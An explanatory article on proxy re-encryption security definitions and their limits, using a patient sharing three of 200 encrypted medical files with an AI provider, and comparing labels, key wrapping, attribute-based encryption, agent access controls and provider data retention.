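Master secret security, which Ateniese and colleagues also required, rules out the trivial scheme, because Bob learns Ana's secret key in it. But a scheme can give Ana two separate secret keys, one for lockboxes that the store can convert and one for those that it can't. If the first conversion reveals the key for convertible lockboxes and nothing ever reveals the other key, the scheme can have both CPA security and master secret security, even though Bob can open every lockbox that Ana might want to share.

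Cohen argues that the CPA definition was poorly adapted from ordinary encryption. In ordinary encryption, it describes normal operation, in which an eavesdropper sees public keys and properly made ciphertexts. When a re-encryption system operates normally, recipients also see properly converted ciphertexts, but the adapted definition leaves out these recipients. Cohen notes that Ivan and Dodis had used a definition much closer to his own in 2003.

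### Honest re-encryption attacks

Cohen's replacement is security against honest re-encryption attacks, or HRA security. The referee encrypts messages of the attacker's choice, numbers the ciphertexts and keeps copies. The attacker can ask the referee to convert any of them by number, including from an honest user to a corrupt one. The referee also keeps track of the challenge and everything converted from it, and refuses to convert any of these for a corrupt user. "Honest" refers to the ciphertexts, all of which the referee has made properly.

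| What the attacker requests | CPA game | HRA game |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encryption key between two honest users | Yes | Yes |
| Re-encryption key from a corrupt user to anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Re-encryption key from an honest user to a corrupt one | No | No |
| Conversion of the challenge for another honest user | Yes | Yes |
| Conversion of the challenge for a corrupt user | No | No |
| Conversion of any other ciphertext from an honest user to a corrupt one | No | Yes |

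The two games differ only in the last row, which is the one that matters to Ana. With an HRA-secure scheme, the provider could receive converted lockboxes for 199 of her files, know what all 199 contain, and still be unable to tell which of two data keys is in the last lockbox.

The attacker in this game also sees each ciphertext before and after its conversion. Cohen, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *HRA-Secure Homomorphic Lattice-Based Proxy Re-Encryption with Tight Security*, give an example of how this can happen in practice. A mobile network operator runs its service on leased hardware, from which ciphertexts can leak. A recipient who collects them can compare them with the converted versions.

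But neither game gives the attacker a re-encryption key from an honest user to a corrupt one, so HRA security provides no guarantee if Bob and the store collude or are the same company.

Cohen also defines re-encryption simulatability, a condition that makes HRA security easier to prove. A scheme meets it if someone without Ana's secret key or the re-encryption key can make a fake converted lockbox that is statistically almost indistinguishable from a real one. This person is given Bob's secret key, both public keys, the original lockbox and the data key inside it. In such a scheme, Bob learns nothing from a conversion except the data key, because he could have made the rest himself.

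Cohen proved that any CPA-secure scheme that meets this condition is also HRA secure. If every conversion that the attacker receives for a corrupt user is replaced with a fake, the attacker can't tell the difference. Making the fakes doesn't require any of the conversions that the CPA rules forbid, so the attacker is then in effect playing the CPA game, which it can't win.

The 2005 pairing scheme passes the test. To convert a lockbox, the store turns (g^(ar), m·Z^r) into (Z^(br), m·Z^r). Someone who knows m and b can produce exactly what the store would have sent by dividing m out of the second part to get Z^r, then raising that to the power b. The trivial scheme fails because a converted lockbox contains Ana's secret key encrypted for Bob, and anyone with Bob's secret key can open that part and see whether it is a fake.

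### Which schemes pass

Cohen proved that two existing schemes were HRA secure, one based on pairings and the other on fully homomorphic encryption. He suspected that many other pairing-based schemes, perhaps all, would also be HRA secure if the proxy added fresh randomness to each re-encryption.

Lattice-based schemes, which researchers favour for resisting quantum computers, did much worse. Their ciphertexts contain small random errors, and a converted ciphertext carried over the errors of the original. Bob could work these out and then find the owner's secret key by solving linear equations. Cohen demonstrated this attack on PICADOR, a published system that distributes encrypted messages to subscribers. Unlike the trivial scheme, PICADOR was a serious design that people had built and measured.

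The first repair that was claimed to be HRA secure turned out not to be. In *Strong Post-Compromise Secure Proxy Re-Encryption* (2019), Davidson, Deo and colleagues mainly wanted to replace a stolen key by converting old ciphertexts to a new key, so that a thief with the old key couldn't tell which converted ciphertext came from which original. Their scheme adds a little fresh noise to each conversion, which they claimed also made it HRA secure. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2025 that the noise is too small. An attacker who averages over enough conversions can cancel it out and recover traces of the owner's secret key.

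Cohen and colleagues add far more noise in their own scheme and prove it HRA secure. A single conversion takes about 2 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer. They calculate that if the underlying cipher has 128 bits of security, meaning roughly that breaking it takes 2^128 steps, the re-encryption scheme keeps about 123 bits. A small leak that doesn't depend on computing power could also raise an attacker's success rate from 50% to at most about 50.00005% at a commonly used setting.

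These figures hold only up to a maximum number of conversions, which the developer must choose in advance. Cohen and colleagues say this maximum is usually between about a thousand and a million. An always-on agent that fetched 50 lockboxes a day would reach a maximum of 1,024 in three weeks.

The scheme is available in OpenFHE, an open-source library for computing on encrypted data. The library contains several variants of lattice re-encryption, and according to a thread on the project's forum, *Fast Proxy Re-Encryption for Publish/Subscribe Systems*, the most secure of them achieves HRA security. Someone evaluating a product built on OpenFHE would therefore have to ask which variant it uses.

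*Single-Hop HRA-Secure Owner-Encrypted Lattice-Based Proxy Re-Encryption*, by Yin, Zhang and colleagues (May 2026), presents a lattice scheme that is HRA secure without such large amounts of noise. The extra noise is on about the same scale as the errors that encryption already adds, but the owner must encrypt everything with her own secret key. That would suit Ana's 200 files, which she encrypted on her laptop. But her cardiologist couldn't encrypt a new letter for her and put it straight into the store, as he could with a scheme that uses her public key. The scheme also allows only one conversion per ciphertext, and its proof relies on a newer assumption that the lattice problem stays hard when some information about the errors leaks.

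### Malformed ciphertexts

HRA security covers only properly made ciphertexts. Cohen illustrates this limit with another artificial scheme. It can be built from any HRA-secure scheme by changing the store's software to send back the re-encryption key when it receives one special symbol, which is not a valid ciphertext. The modified scheme is still HRA secure, because the referee never produces that symbol. But a provider that sends the symbol to the store gets the key that converts all of Ana's lockboxes.

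Real schemes can have a less obvious version of this problem. In the 1998 scheme, a lockbox is (m·g^r, g^(ar)), and anyone can double the left-hand number to get a valid lockbox for 2m. Suppose the provider has obtained a copy of the diary's lockbox, and its agent can save its own notes in Ana's store and read them back. The provider doubles the left-hand number and saves the result as the lockbox of a new note. This lockbox doesn't match the diary's, so the store converts it. The provider opens it, gets 2m and halves it to recover m.

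With the small numbers from the earlier example, the lockbox (18, 3) becomes (36, 3), or (13, 3) modulo 23. The store has no reason to refuse this lockbox and converts it to (13, 16). The provider recovers the mask, 12, as before, and computes 13/12 = 3 modulo 23. Half of 3 modulo 23 is 13, the diary's data key, because 2 × 13 = 26, which is 3 modulo 23.

Security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, or CCA security, rules this out. In the CCA game, the attacker can submit ciphertexts it has made or altered to be converted or decrypted. The referee refuses only requests that would amount to decrypting the challenge ciphertext.

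For ordinary encryption, this requires that nobody be able to alter a ciphertext in a useful way. A re-encryption scheme can't adopt that rule unchanged, because the store has to alter a lockbox to convert it. The definition must permit that change and no other. *Chosen-Ciphertext Secure Proxy Re-Encryption* (Canetti and Hohenberger, 2007) gives such a definition, both as a game and in a stricter form that is meant to hold even when the scheme runs alongside other protocols. The scheme in that paper is two-way.

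Libert and Vergnaud followed in 2008 with a one-way scheme. It meets a slightly relaxed definition, replayable CCA security, under which turning a ciphertext into a different ciphertext for the same message doesn't count as a break. The doubling attack would still count, since it changes the message from m to 2m.

Whether a service needs CCA security depends on who can put ciphertexts into it. Anyone can send an email, so Wussler's draft standard for forwarding includes precautions against specially constructed messages. The same risk applies to a store where doctors upload letters or an AI agent both reads and writes. If only Ana can add files and the store converts only those files, HRA security may be enough.

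*Laocoön* (2019), an electronic voting protocol, uses a scheme that is only CPA secure. The paper argues that this is sufficient because voters and election authorities don't have to answer decryption requests during an election. That is a reasonable argument for doing without CCA security, but it doesn't address Cohen's objection, which concerns what a recipient can learn from ordinary conversions.

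HRA security also assumes that corrupt users have properly made keys, because the referee generates them. The definition does not cover a provider that publishes a specially constructed public key to try to get a revealing re-encryption key from Ana.

### Attackers who choose their victims as they go

Most of the older proofs assume a "selective" attacker, which has to announce at the start which users it will corrupt. Real attackers are "adaptive", meaning they break into one account, look at what they find and then decide where to go next.

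A proof that covers only attackers who choose at the start which users to corrupt can be extended to attackers who choose as they go. A standard method is to guess the set of corrupted users in advance. With n users there are 2^n possible sets, so the guess is right with probability 1/2^n, and the proof becomes weaker by a factor of 2^n. Starting from 128 bits of security, 88 remain with 40 users and none with 128. At that point the proof no longer rules out an attack, though this doesn't mean that one exists.

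Fuchsbauer, Kamath Hosdurg and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptively secure proxy re-encryption*, reduced this loss for several one-way schemes, including the pairing schemes of Ateniese and colleagues. In their analysis, the loss depends on the network that the re-encryption keys form between users. If the network is a chain or a tree, the loss is far smaller than 2^n. For other networks, it grows exponentially with the network's depth and the number of keys that lead to one user.

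Even the better result may be too weak to help a large service. Cohen and colleagues put the loss for a binary tree at n^(O(log n)) and judged it impractical for systems with many clients. With 1,000 users, n^(log n) is about 2^100, although the actual loss depends on constants that the O notation omits.

In *Adaptively-Secure Proxy Re-Encryption with Tight Security* (March 2026), Qian, Chen and Han presented four schemes that largely avoid the loss. Two are HRA secure against adaptive attackers, and the other two are CCA secure. All four are two-way, so they don't solve the problem for one-way schemes.

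### Hiding who shares with whom

None of the definitions so far requires a scheme to hide who has delegated to whom from the store, or from a burglar who copies its disks. A re-encryption key from Ana to a service that specialises in cancer treatment can reveal something sensitive about her even if all her files stay secret.

In the 1998 scheme, someone who steals a re-encryption key can work out which users it belongs to by trial and error. They raise each public key they know to the power of the re-encryption key and check whether the result is another known public key. In the example, the re-encryption key is 6 and Ana's public key is 18. 18^6 modulo 23 is 8, Bob's public key, so the stolen key must re-encrypt Ana's data for Bob.

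Ateniese, Benson and Hohenberger proposed key-private re-encryption in 2009 to prevent this. *Laocoön* explains that with this property, an attacker who compromises the proxy can't work out from a re-encryption key who the owner and recipient are. Their scheme is one-way and CPA secure, but Cohen warns that key privacy does not in general imply HRA security. Key privacy also doesn't remove other clues. If Ana logs in to the store under her own name and the provider collects converted lockboxes from its own servers, the store knows who they are without looking at any keys.

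### What the definitions leave out

In all of these games, the attacker may already know what is in the files it receives. The provider can keep Ana's three files, train a model on them or sell them without violating any of the definitions. It can also use them to learn about files she didn't share. If the cardiologist's letter quotes a fourth blood test, the provider knows the result, no matter how secure that test's lockbox is.

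The two messages in a challenge must have the same length, so the definitions don't promise to hide a message's length. This doesn't matter for data keys, which are all 128 bits long, but an encrypted 40-megabyte scan is easy to tell from an encrypted diary entry. The attacker in the game also can't measure how long calculations take. On real machines, these times can reveal information about secret values, and Cohen and colleagues write that practical software has to take the same time whatever those values are.

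Ana also can't tell from any of this who opened what, or when. She could ask the store for a list of the lockboxes it converted, but the definitions don't require it to keep one or report it accurately. Even an honest store can only record when it converted a lockbox, because once the provider has the data key, it can decrypt its copy of the file as often as it likes without contacting the store.

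A store that ignores the provider's requests or deletes Ana's files doesn't win any of these games either, because the definitions are about secrecy and neither action reveals her data.

For the other 197 files, the most important omission concerns conversions that Ana didn't approve. In the HRA game, the referee prevents anyone from converting the challenge for a corrupt user. In real life, the store has to prevent this, and a proof of HRA security assumes that it does. Lee (2017), in *Improved Security Notions for Proxy Re-Encryption to Enforce Access Control*, objected that existing definitions didn't adequately deal with a server that performs unauthorised conversions, although selective sharing is an obvious use for re-encryption. Lee proposed stricter definitions.

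## Limiting access to single items, and taking it back

A plain re-encryption key can convert all 200 of Ana's lockboxes, so she relies on the store not to convert the 197 that should stay closed to her AI provider. *Advancements in Proxy Re-Encryption*, a thesis on using re-encryption for access control, defines authenticated re-encryption, which lets people verify who initiated a conversion. An honest provider could then reject a file that Ana never meant to send, but a provider that wanted the file would have little reason to check.

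Ana could instead make a separate key pair for each file. A re-encryption key made from one pair doesn't work on lockboxes made with another pair, so even a plain scheme would give her per-item access, in which each grant opens only one chosen file. But she would have 200 secret keys to look after, and her cardiologist would need a different public key for every letter.

### Labels on lockboxes

*Type-Based Proxy Re-encryption and Its Construction* (Tang, 2008) achieved a similar separation with a single key pair. The sender assigns each message a type when encrypting it, and a re-encryption key converts only messages of one type. *A Type-and-Identity-Based Proxy Re-encryption Scheme and Its Application in Healthcare* (Ibraimi, Tang and colleagues, 2008) applied the idea to medical records. *Conditional Proxy Re-Encryption Secure against Chosen-Ciphertext Attacks* (Weng, Deng and colleagues,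 2009) introduced conditional re-encryption, in which the proxy can convert only ciphertexts that meet a condition set by the owner. The condition is usually a label, such as a word or number, that has to match the label in the re-encryption key.

The label is part of the calculation that makes the lockbox, so the store can't bypass the label by editing a file name. For the same reason, whoever encrypts the file has to choose the label at that moment, perhaps years before Ana knows who she will want to share the file with.

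Suppose Ana labelled her files by category, and 12 of them are blood tests. A key for "blood test" would open all 12, although she wants to share only two. To avoid this, she needs to have given every file its own label, and then her three-file grant takes three re-encryption keys. She can change a file's label later by opening the lockbox with her secret key and locking the data key again under the new label. But once she has the data key, she could just as easily lock it for the provider.

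Labels are most useful if they still limit access when the store and the provider collude. The security games for type-based and conditional schemes generally test this. The attacker can have the provider's secret key, along with re-encryption keys from Ana to the provider for every label except the one on the challenge. If a scheme passes, a store and a provider that pool their keys for "blood test" still learn nothing about a lockbox labelled "diary". They can, however, open all 12 blood tests, including any the store was supposed to hold back.

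Weng and colleagues claimed that their scheme was secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. *On the Security of a Conditional Proxy Re-Encryption* (Zhang and Chen, 2009) showed that it was not, even under the original paper's definition. In September of that year, *Efficient Conditional Proxy Re-Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2009) presented stricter definitions and a faster scheme. The new scheme's security proof uses the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as if its outputs were truly random.

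### One key for several labels

Three keys are manageable, but granting access to 80 separately labelled files would take 80 keys. *CCA-Secure Key-Aggregate Proxy Re-Encryption for Secure Cloud Storage* (Chen, Fan and Tseng, 2024) presents a scheme in which one re-encryption key covers any set of labels the owner picks. The key consists of two numbers, however large the set is.

Their lockbox puts two masks on the data key. The re-encryption key from the 2005 pairing scheme, g^(b/a), removes the first. The second depends on the label. To set it up, Ana picks another secret number, x, and decides how many labels she will ever need. For ten labels, she publishes g^x, g^(x^2) and so on up to g^(x^20), except g^(x^11). The second mask is Z^(x^11) raised to a new random power for each lockbox, so removing it requires the power of x missing from the list.

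Suppose the three files have labels 2, 5 and 9. Ana subtracts each label from 11, which gives 9, 6 and 2. She multiplies g^(x^9), g^(x^6) and g^(x^2) together and raises the product to the power of another secret number. This gives the second part of the re-encryption key.

A lockbox with label 5 contains x^5 in an exponent. When the store pairs it with the three numbers, the powers of x multiply, and it gets x^14, x^11 and x^7. The store can calculate the parts with x^14 and x^7 from the published list and divide them out, which leaves x^11 and therefore the mask. If the store tries this on the diary, which has label 7, it gets x^16, x^13 and x^9. None of them is x^11, so the mask stays on. (The extra secret number prevents people from doing all this with the published list alone. Pairing leaves behind a factor containing that number, and only the re-encryption key can cancel it.)

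Ana's re-encryption key is short, but this requires a long public key. If each of her 200 files has its own label, the published list has 399 numbers. The number of labels available is also fixed when she makes her key pair, so a 201st file would have to share a label unless she had left room for more. Chen and colleagues mention a later extension, by Fan and others, that supports sets of conditions that change.

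The proof is narrower than the ones for ordinary conditional schemes. In the game that Chen and colleagues define, an attacker with the provider's secret key can receive converted files but can't have any re-encryption key from Ana to the provider, whatever labels it covers. So the proof doesn't cover collusion between the store and the provider.

In the formulas, the first part of the re-encryption key depends on the provider but not on the labels, and the second part depends on the labels but not on the provider. If Ana shares her diary with a therapist, the store receives a second part that works on label 7. A dishonest store could combine it with the provider's first part and convert the diary for the provider. Each grant Ana makes therefore adds to what the store could give to everyone else.

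### Identities and dates

Identity-based schemes let people use a name or an email address as a public key, so Ana could delegate to a provider without first looking up its key. Conditional versions add a label like the one described above. Ana still has to set it when she encrypts, and she still needs three keys for three separately labelled files. Liang, Chu and colleagues (2014) also allowed repeated conversions in *Chosen-ciphertext secure multi-hop identity-based conditional proxy re-encryption*.

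The drawback is that users can't make their own secret keys. A key generation centre calculates them from the names, so it can also decrypt everything. Proofs about labels don't protect users from the centre. Ana refused to give her store that much power, and here she would have to give it to another company. An employer that already controls its staff's accounts may not mind.

Labels can also be dates. In 2005, Ateniese and colleagues described a scheme for temporary delegation in which a trusted server broadcasts a new random number in each period, and delegations for one period don't work in the next. *Revisiting Proxy Re-Encryption* (2018) adds forward secrecy, so someone who steals today's secret key can't open ciphertexts from earlier periods. Even if a store and a provider colluded and obtained Ana's whole December key, they couldn't open her November files. Her January files wouldn't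 be protected, because each period's key is derived from the one before.

The paper suggests the method for sharing data and messages for a short time. The date is an awkward limit for an archive like Ana's because it refers to when a file was encrypted, not to the current date. A key for December covers files that people encrypt for her in December. If her three files come from three different months, she needs three keys, and each key also opens everything else encrypted for her that month.

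### Wrapping the data keys directly

A simple alternative to all of these schemes is for Ana to re-encrypt the three data keys for the provider herself. Encrypting one key under another, called key wrapping, is standard practice. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it to protect passwords and other credentials from AI agents. The system encrypts the stored data once with one key and wraps that key separately for each device allowed to unlock the data. A device can then be added by wrapping the key once more, without re-encrypting the data.

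Wrapping lets Ana grant access item by item without labels, so she can choose the files today regardless of what she called them when she uploaded them. The store never receives anything that could open a fourth file, so it can't gain access to one by colluding. The proof requires only ordinary public-key encryption.

The table compares the work that Ana has to do under each method.

| What Ana wants to share | Direct wrapping | Conditional re-encryption |
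|---|---|---|
| Three existing files with one provider | 3 wrapped data keys | 3 re-encryption keys, if every file has its own label |
| 12 existing blood tests with 10 recipients | 120 wrapped data keys | 10 re-encryption keys for "blood test" |
| A blood test that arrives next month | 1 wrapped data key, made after it arrives | Nothing more, if she has already shared that label |

Re-encryption saves Ana nothing for her actual request. It becomes useful when there are many recipients, when the files change often, or when she is offline and other people are adding files for her. In these cases, she also shares a category rather than a single item. Nobody can grant access individually to a file that doesn't exist yet, so Ana has to choose a label in advance and trust her clinic to use it correctly.

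Conversion speed is rarely the deciding factor, because a conversion takes only milliseconds, but the surrounding system can be far slower. *Blockchain based Proxy Re-Encryption Scheme for Secure IoT Data Sharing* (2018) reports a prototype that took 48 seconds on average to share encrypted sensor data after a request. Re-encryption added about 18 seconds of that, a 60% increase, which the paper attributes to recording the re-encryption key on a blockchain.

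### Attribute-based encryption

Attribute-based encryption doesn't need a proxy to convert anything. In the most common form, the sender encrypts a file under a policy such as "cardiologist AND works at St Mary's", and an authority gives each user a secret key for that user's attributes. Anyone whose attributes satisfy the policy can decrypt the file. In a secure scheme, two people can't pool their attributes, so a cardiologist from another hospital and a porter from St Mary's can't open the file together.

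This suits a hospital with thousands of staff, because nobody has to make a list of recipients. It suits Ana less well, because she would have to write the policy when she encrypts each file, and the authority that issues the keys could make itself a key for any policy. To share exactly three files, she would need an attribute for each one, which would mean handing out a key per file again. *Multiparty Authorization for Secure Data Storage in Cloud Environments* (Paul and Sinha, 2025) also lists heavy computation and key management among the method's disadvantages.

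Removing a user is harder still, because that person keeps the secret key. *PIRATTE* (2012) solves this by bringing back a proxy and using the same secret sharing as Umbral. If the system allows for only one removal, finding the secret takes two points. Each user has one and the proxy supplies the other. To remove Bob, the authority gives the proxy Bob's own point. Bob then gets no second point from the proxy and can no longer find the secret, but everyone else still can. For up to t removals, the proxy supplies t points. The designer has to choose t at the start, and the proxy has to switch to the new points when told to.

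*Fast Revocable Attribute-Based Encryption with Data Integrity for Internet of Things* (2025) changes the ciphertext instead. It adds a further policy with an AND, so "cardiologist" might become "cardiologist AND joined after June". This uses only public information, so a store could do it without being able to read the file. But Bob's old key still works on any copy of the old ciphertext he has saved. The paper's security game reflects this by letting the attacker decrypt messages before the revocation and testing only what happens afterwards.

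### What withdrawal can undo

With proxy re-encryption, Ana can withdraw access by telling the store to delete the re-encryption key. If the store obeys, it can't convert any more lockboxes for the provider. But the provider's secret key still opens lockboxes the store has already converted, and the deletion doesn't affect any data key or plaintext the provider already has. Direct wrapping has the same limit, because the provider may still have copies of the three wrapped keys after Ana deletes them from the store.

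Ana can still protect a file if the provider kept only the data key and not the file. The store can refuse to send the file again, or Ana can encrypt it with a new data key. With standard encryption, as Lehmann explains in *Updatable Encryption & Key Rotation*, the owner has to download everything, encrypt it again and upload it. If Ana's 200 files were all 40-megabyte scans, she would have to transfer 8 gigabytes in each direction. With updatable encryption, the owner instead sends the store a short token, which the store uses to move the ciphertexts to a new key without decrypting them.

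Converting Ana's lockboxes to a new public key takes much less work, and it helps if somebody has stolen her secret key. But it doesn't protect against a provider that kept a data key, because the new lockbox contains the same data key as the old one.

Many re-encryption schemes are also a poor way to replace a stolen key. Suppose a thief has copied Ana's secret key, 3, and she wants to change it to 7. In the 1998 scheme, she would give the store 7/3, which is 6 modulo 11, and the store would use it to convert all her lockboxes. But if the thief also gets the 6, he can multiply it by 3 to get 18, which is 7 modulo 11, Ana's new secret key. *Advancements in Proxy Re-Encryption* argues that many schemes are unsuitable for recovering from a stolen key because their designers didn't consider withdrawing access.

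Davidson and colleagues wrote their 2019 definition of post-compromise security for this situation. It requires that a thief who has both the old secret key and the token used for the conversion still cannot match a converted ciphertext to its original. The 1998 scheme fails because the left-hand number in a lockbox stays the same. Davidson and colleagues also give examples showing that their definition is stronger than earlier ones with similar aims. However, their own lattice scheme would be risky for sharing files with a provider, because Cohen and colleagues found a flaw in its claim of HRA security.

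To withdraw access, the owner may also have to stay online, which removes the main benefit of re-encryption. Paul and Sinha describe cloud systems that use re-encryption to shut out users who have lost an attribute. The owner has to send the re-encryption keys promptly, because the removed user can keep reading until she does.

*Efficient Quantum-resistant Delegable Data Analysis Scheme with Revocation and Keyword Search* (Han, Han and Zhou, December 2025) describes a way for a phone user to search encrypted data and calculate weighted sums from them. The phone needs help from a server, which in turn needs short-term keys that depend on updates from a central authority. The authority can withdraw the right to one calculation by stopping the updates for it, without affecting the user's other rights. The user can also lend these rights to another device for a limited time, because the timestamps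 on the keys and ciphertexts have to match. The scheme uses functional encryption rather than re-encryption, and the recipient learns only the sum. It could give somebody a risk score calculated from Ana's blood values, but it couldn't run an assistant that explains a cardiologist's letter.

### Permissions for AI agents

Most recent work on restricting AI agents controls what an agent may ask for and doesn't rely on encrypting the data. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that write rules for agents, give them limited credentials, check their requests and track where the data go afterwards.

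Kim and Kim (2026) built a small example, described in *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks*. The user assigns each agent a high, medium or low level of trust, and an authorization server issues a session key that lasts two hours, one hour or five minutes from its first use. The agent logs in by proving that it has the key. The website then checks each request against the user's settings and returns an error if they don't allow it.

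For Ana, this would be more convenient than labels. She could tick three files, then change her mind and tick a fourth, and nobody would have to change a lockbox. She could also set limits that depend on the time of day or on what the agent has already done, which are difficult to express in a re-encryption key. But the website in this design can read the data it holds, and it enforces the rules itself. If it makes a mistake or someone breaks into it, no encryption would stop the agent from getting the other 197 files.

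Credentials are a weak point too, because an agent that holds a password can leak it. Yu and colleagues cite an audit of 17,022 add-on skills for AI agents that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them. In their protocol, the agent never holds the credential. The agent proposes one specific operation, the user approves it on a device, and a separate program called the custodian carries it out and returns the result. The custodian stores the credential encrypted, and the user's approval includes the key to decrypt it.

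This adds less than a millisecond of computing per request, although Ana or something acting for her has to approve each one. The custodian holds the credential in memory while it works, and Yu and colleagues rely on special hardware to protect it. If the operation is "fetch the March blood test", the agent receives the blood test. The protocol prevents the agent from using Ana's password again, but it doesn't limit what happens to the file.

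A rule can also lose some of its limits between the user and the service that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person. If the system turns this into a general permission to send mail, the mail service can check the credential correctly and still let the agent write to anybody. A label in a re-encryption key can't be lost this way, because the conversion fails without it.

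Zhou and Zhang reach much the same conclusion about withdrawing access as the cryptographers. Cancelling an agent's access can block later reads, but it doesn't necessarily stop a request the agent has already submitted, and it can't recall information a recipient has already received. Zhou and Zhang also treat reading a document and sending it to an outside service for processing as separate acts that need separate permissions. Ana's assistant runs on the AI provider's servers, so for her the two happen together.

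## When the AI provider is the recipient

Every re-encryption scheme described so far ends with Bob opening a converted lockbox with his own secret key. When Bob is an AI provider, three facts determine what it can read:

1. A correct re-encryption scheme lets the recipient decrypt whatever the store converts for it.
2. An ordinary language model works on plaintext that software has cut into tokens.
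3. The provider controls the memory of the computers that run the model.

Together they mean that the provider can read every file Ana grants it.

A provider that holds the recipient's secret key can decrypt every item re-encrypted for that recipient. If somebody else kept the key and passed on only what the model needs, the provider could still read those items, because the model needs the plaintext, which would be in memory that the provider controls.

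### What would have to be different

The definition of re-encryption includes correctness, which means that if Ana encrypts m and the store converts the result for Bob, Bob must get m when he decrypts it. In the small-number example, Bob got 13 because Ana's laptop had encrypted 13. A better re-encryption scheme therefore can't keep the provider from reading Ana's three files when the provider is the recipient.

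Ana could use a different kind of encryption, such as Han, Han and Zhou's functional encryption scheme, in which the recipient learns only a weighted sum. She could also have the store convert her lockboxes for a key the provider doesn't hold, such as one on her phone. But then the provider's ordinary servers couldn't run the model on her files.

A language model needs plaintext because of how it takes in text. The model has a table with a row of numbers for each token, and it uses the token's number to find the right row. Training adjusts these rows to reflect how people use the words. An encrypted letter is a string of random-looking bytes, so any rows the model fetched for it would have nothing to do with Ana's heart.

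Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid this, because the server would do the model's arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but the method is slow. Proton considered it for its AI assistant, Lumo, and rejected it as impractical, citing experiments in which a reply took more than a day.

Ana can take the memory out of the provider's control by running a model on her own laptop. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that can work this way. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. If the search and the model both run on Ana's device, her files never leave it, and she can use the assistant offline. But a phone or laptop has limited memory and power, and the small models that fit on one generally store less knowledge and reason less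 well than large ones.

As a compromise, some systems search on the device and have a model in the cloud write the answer. The provider then receives the passages the device found, which in Ana's case would be the relevant parts of her blood tests and letter.

With an enclave, the model would stay in the provider's data centre, but the enclave itself would hold the recipient's secret key. Ana would have to trust the hardware.

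### Proxy, recipient or both

An AI company could also run the store. If it keeps Ana's 200 encrypted files and converts three lockboxes for her cardiologist, it is only the proxy. It has no secret key for any of the lockboxes, so it can't read the files or run a model on them. It does learn how large the files are and when the cardiologist asks for one.

If a separate company runs the store and the AI provider is only the recipient, the assistant can do its job. The provider can read only the three files Ana shared, as long as the scheme is HRA secure and either labels or an honest store protects the other 197.

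A company that offers both storage and an assistant may be both the proxy and the recipient. It then has the re-encryption key and the recipient's secret key from the start, as if a separate proxy and recipient had colluded. It can convert the diary's lockbox and open it without asking anybody. Neither CPA nor HRA security covers this case, and in the 1998 scheme the company could also calculate Ana's own secret key.

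The table shows how many of the 200 files the AI company can read when Ana shares three. In the last column, every file has its own label, and the scheme's security proof covers collusion.

| Role of the AI company | Plain re-encryption key | Separate label for every file |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy only, with the cardiologist as recipient | None, or 200 if the cardiologist colludes | None, or 3 if the cardiologist colludes |
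| Recipient only | 3, or 200 if the store colludes | 3 |
| Both proxy and recipient | 200 | 3 |

The 200 in the bottom row counts the files that the company could open, whether or not it ever does. (If Ana had locked her diary with the non-convertible kind of encryption in the 2005 pairing scheme, the company could read only 199.)

The 3 in the bottom row depends on which scheme is used. For example, the key-aggregate scheme of Chen and colleagues has no proof of security against collusion.

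Ana would get the same 3 by wrapping the three data keys directly for the company.

### What Ana gains

Ana still gains some protection if the store is independent and follows her instructions. The provider can read only three files instead of 200, and the model can't leak a diary it never received.

An attacker who copies the store's disks gets only ciphertexts and re-encryption keys, which can't decrypt anything without a recipient's secret key. An attacker who breaks into the provider gets the three files, if the provider kept them, and perhaps its secret key. To read the other 197 files with that key, the attacker would also need to have the store convert their lockboxes, or to steal the lockboxes and the re-encryption key. With a plain scheme, two successful break-ins therefore expose all 200 files.

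The store can also log every conversion, which is more useful when the store and the AI provider are separate companies. If the provider's agent requested 40 lockboxes one night, an honest store's log would show it even if the provider's own records did not.

### Copies that outlast the grant

Withdrawing the grant doesn't affect the copies the provider made while answering Ana's question. OpenAI's developer documentation shows how many copies there can be. The table gives the ordinary rules for an assistant a company has built on OpenAI's models.

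| What OpenAI stores | For how long |
|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm |
| Responses, when the developer uses the default settings of the Responses API | At least 30 days |
| Cached calculations from the prompt | Up to 24 hours |
| Uploaded files | Until the developer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the developer has set |
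| Vector stores, which make documents searchable by meaning | Until the developer deletes them, plus 30 days |

The cached calculations are two lists of numbers, called keys and values, that a model computes for each token in a prompt and uses again when it processes later tokens. These keys are not encryption keys. Saving the lists lets the model avoid starting from the beginning when the same text comes up again. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form on the machines that run the model, but those machines have to be able to use them.

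Some business customers can get stricter terms with OpenAI's approval. Under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI leaves prompts and responses out of its abuse-monitoring logs, but the terms don't apply to uploaded files or vector stores. OpenAI may also withdraw a model from Zero Data Retention for a particular customer, with notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it.

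Providers want to retain data partly because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI's alternative is Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its category and severity but don't see the text. Images that appear to show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

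This does restrict employees, but the automated systems still use the customer's content. Promises about retention and staff access limit what a provider does with Ana's files after it has them in readable form, without changing any of the three facts that let it read them.

### Recovering text from embeddings

A vector store contains embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages. Passages about similar things have similar embeddings. To find passages about cholesterol in Ana's files, a search system embeds her question and looks for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding.

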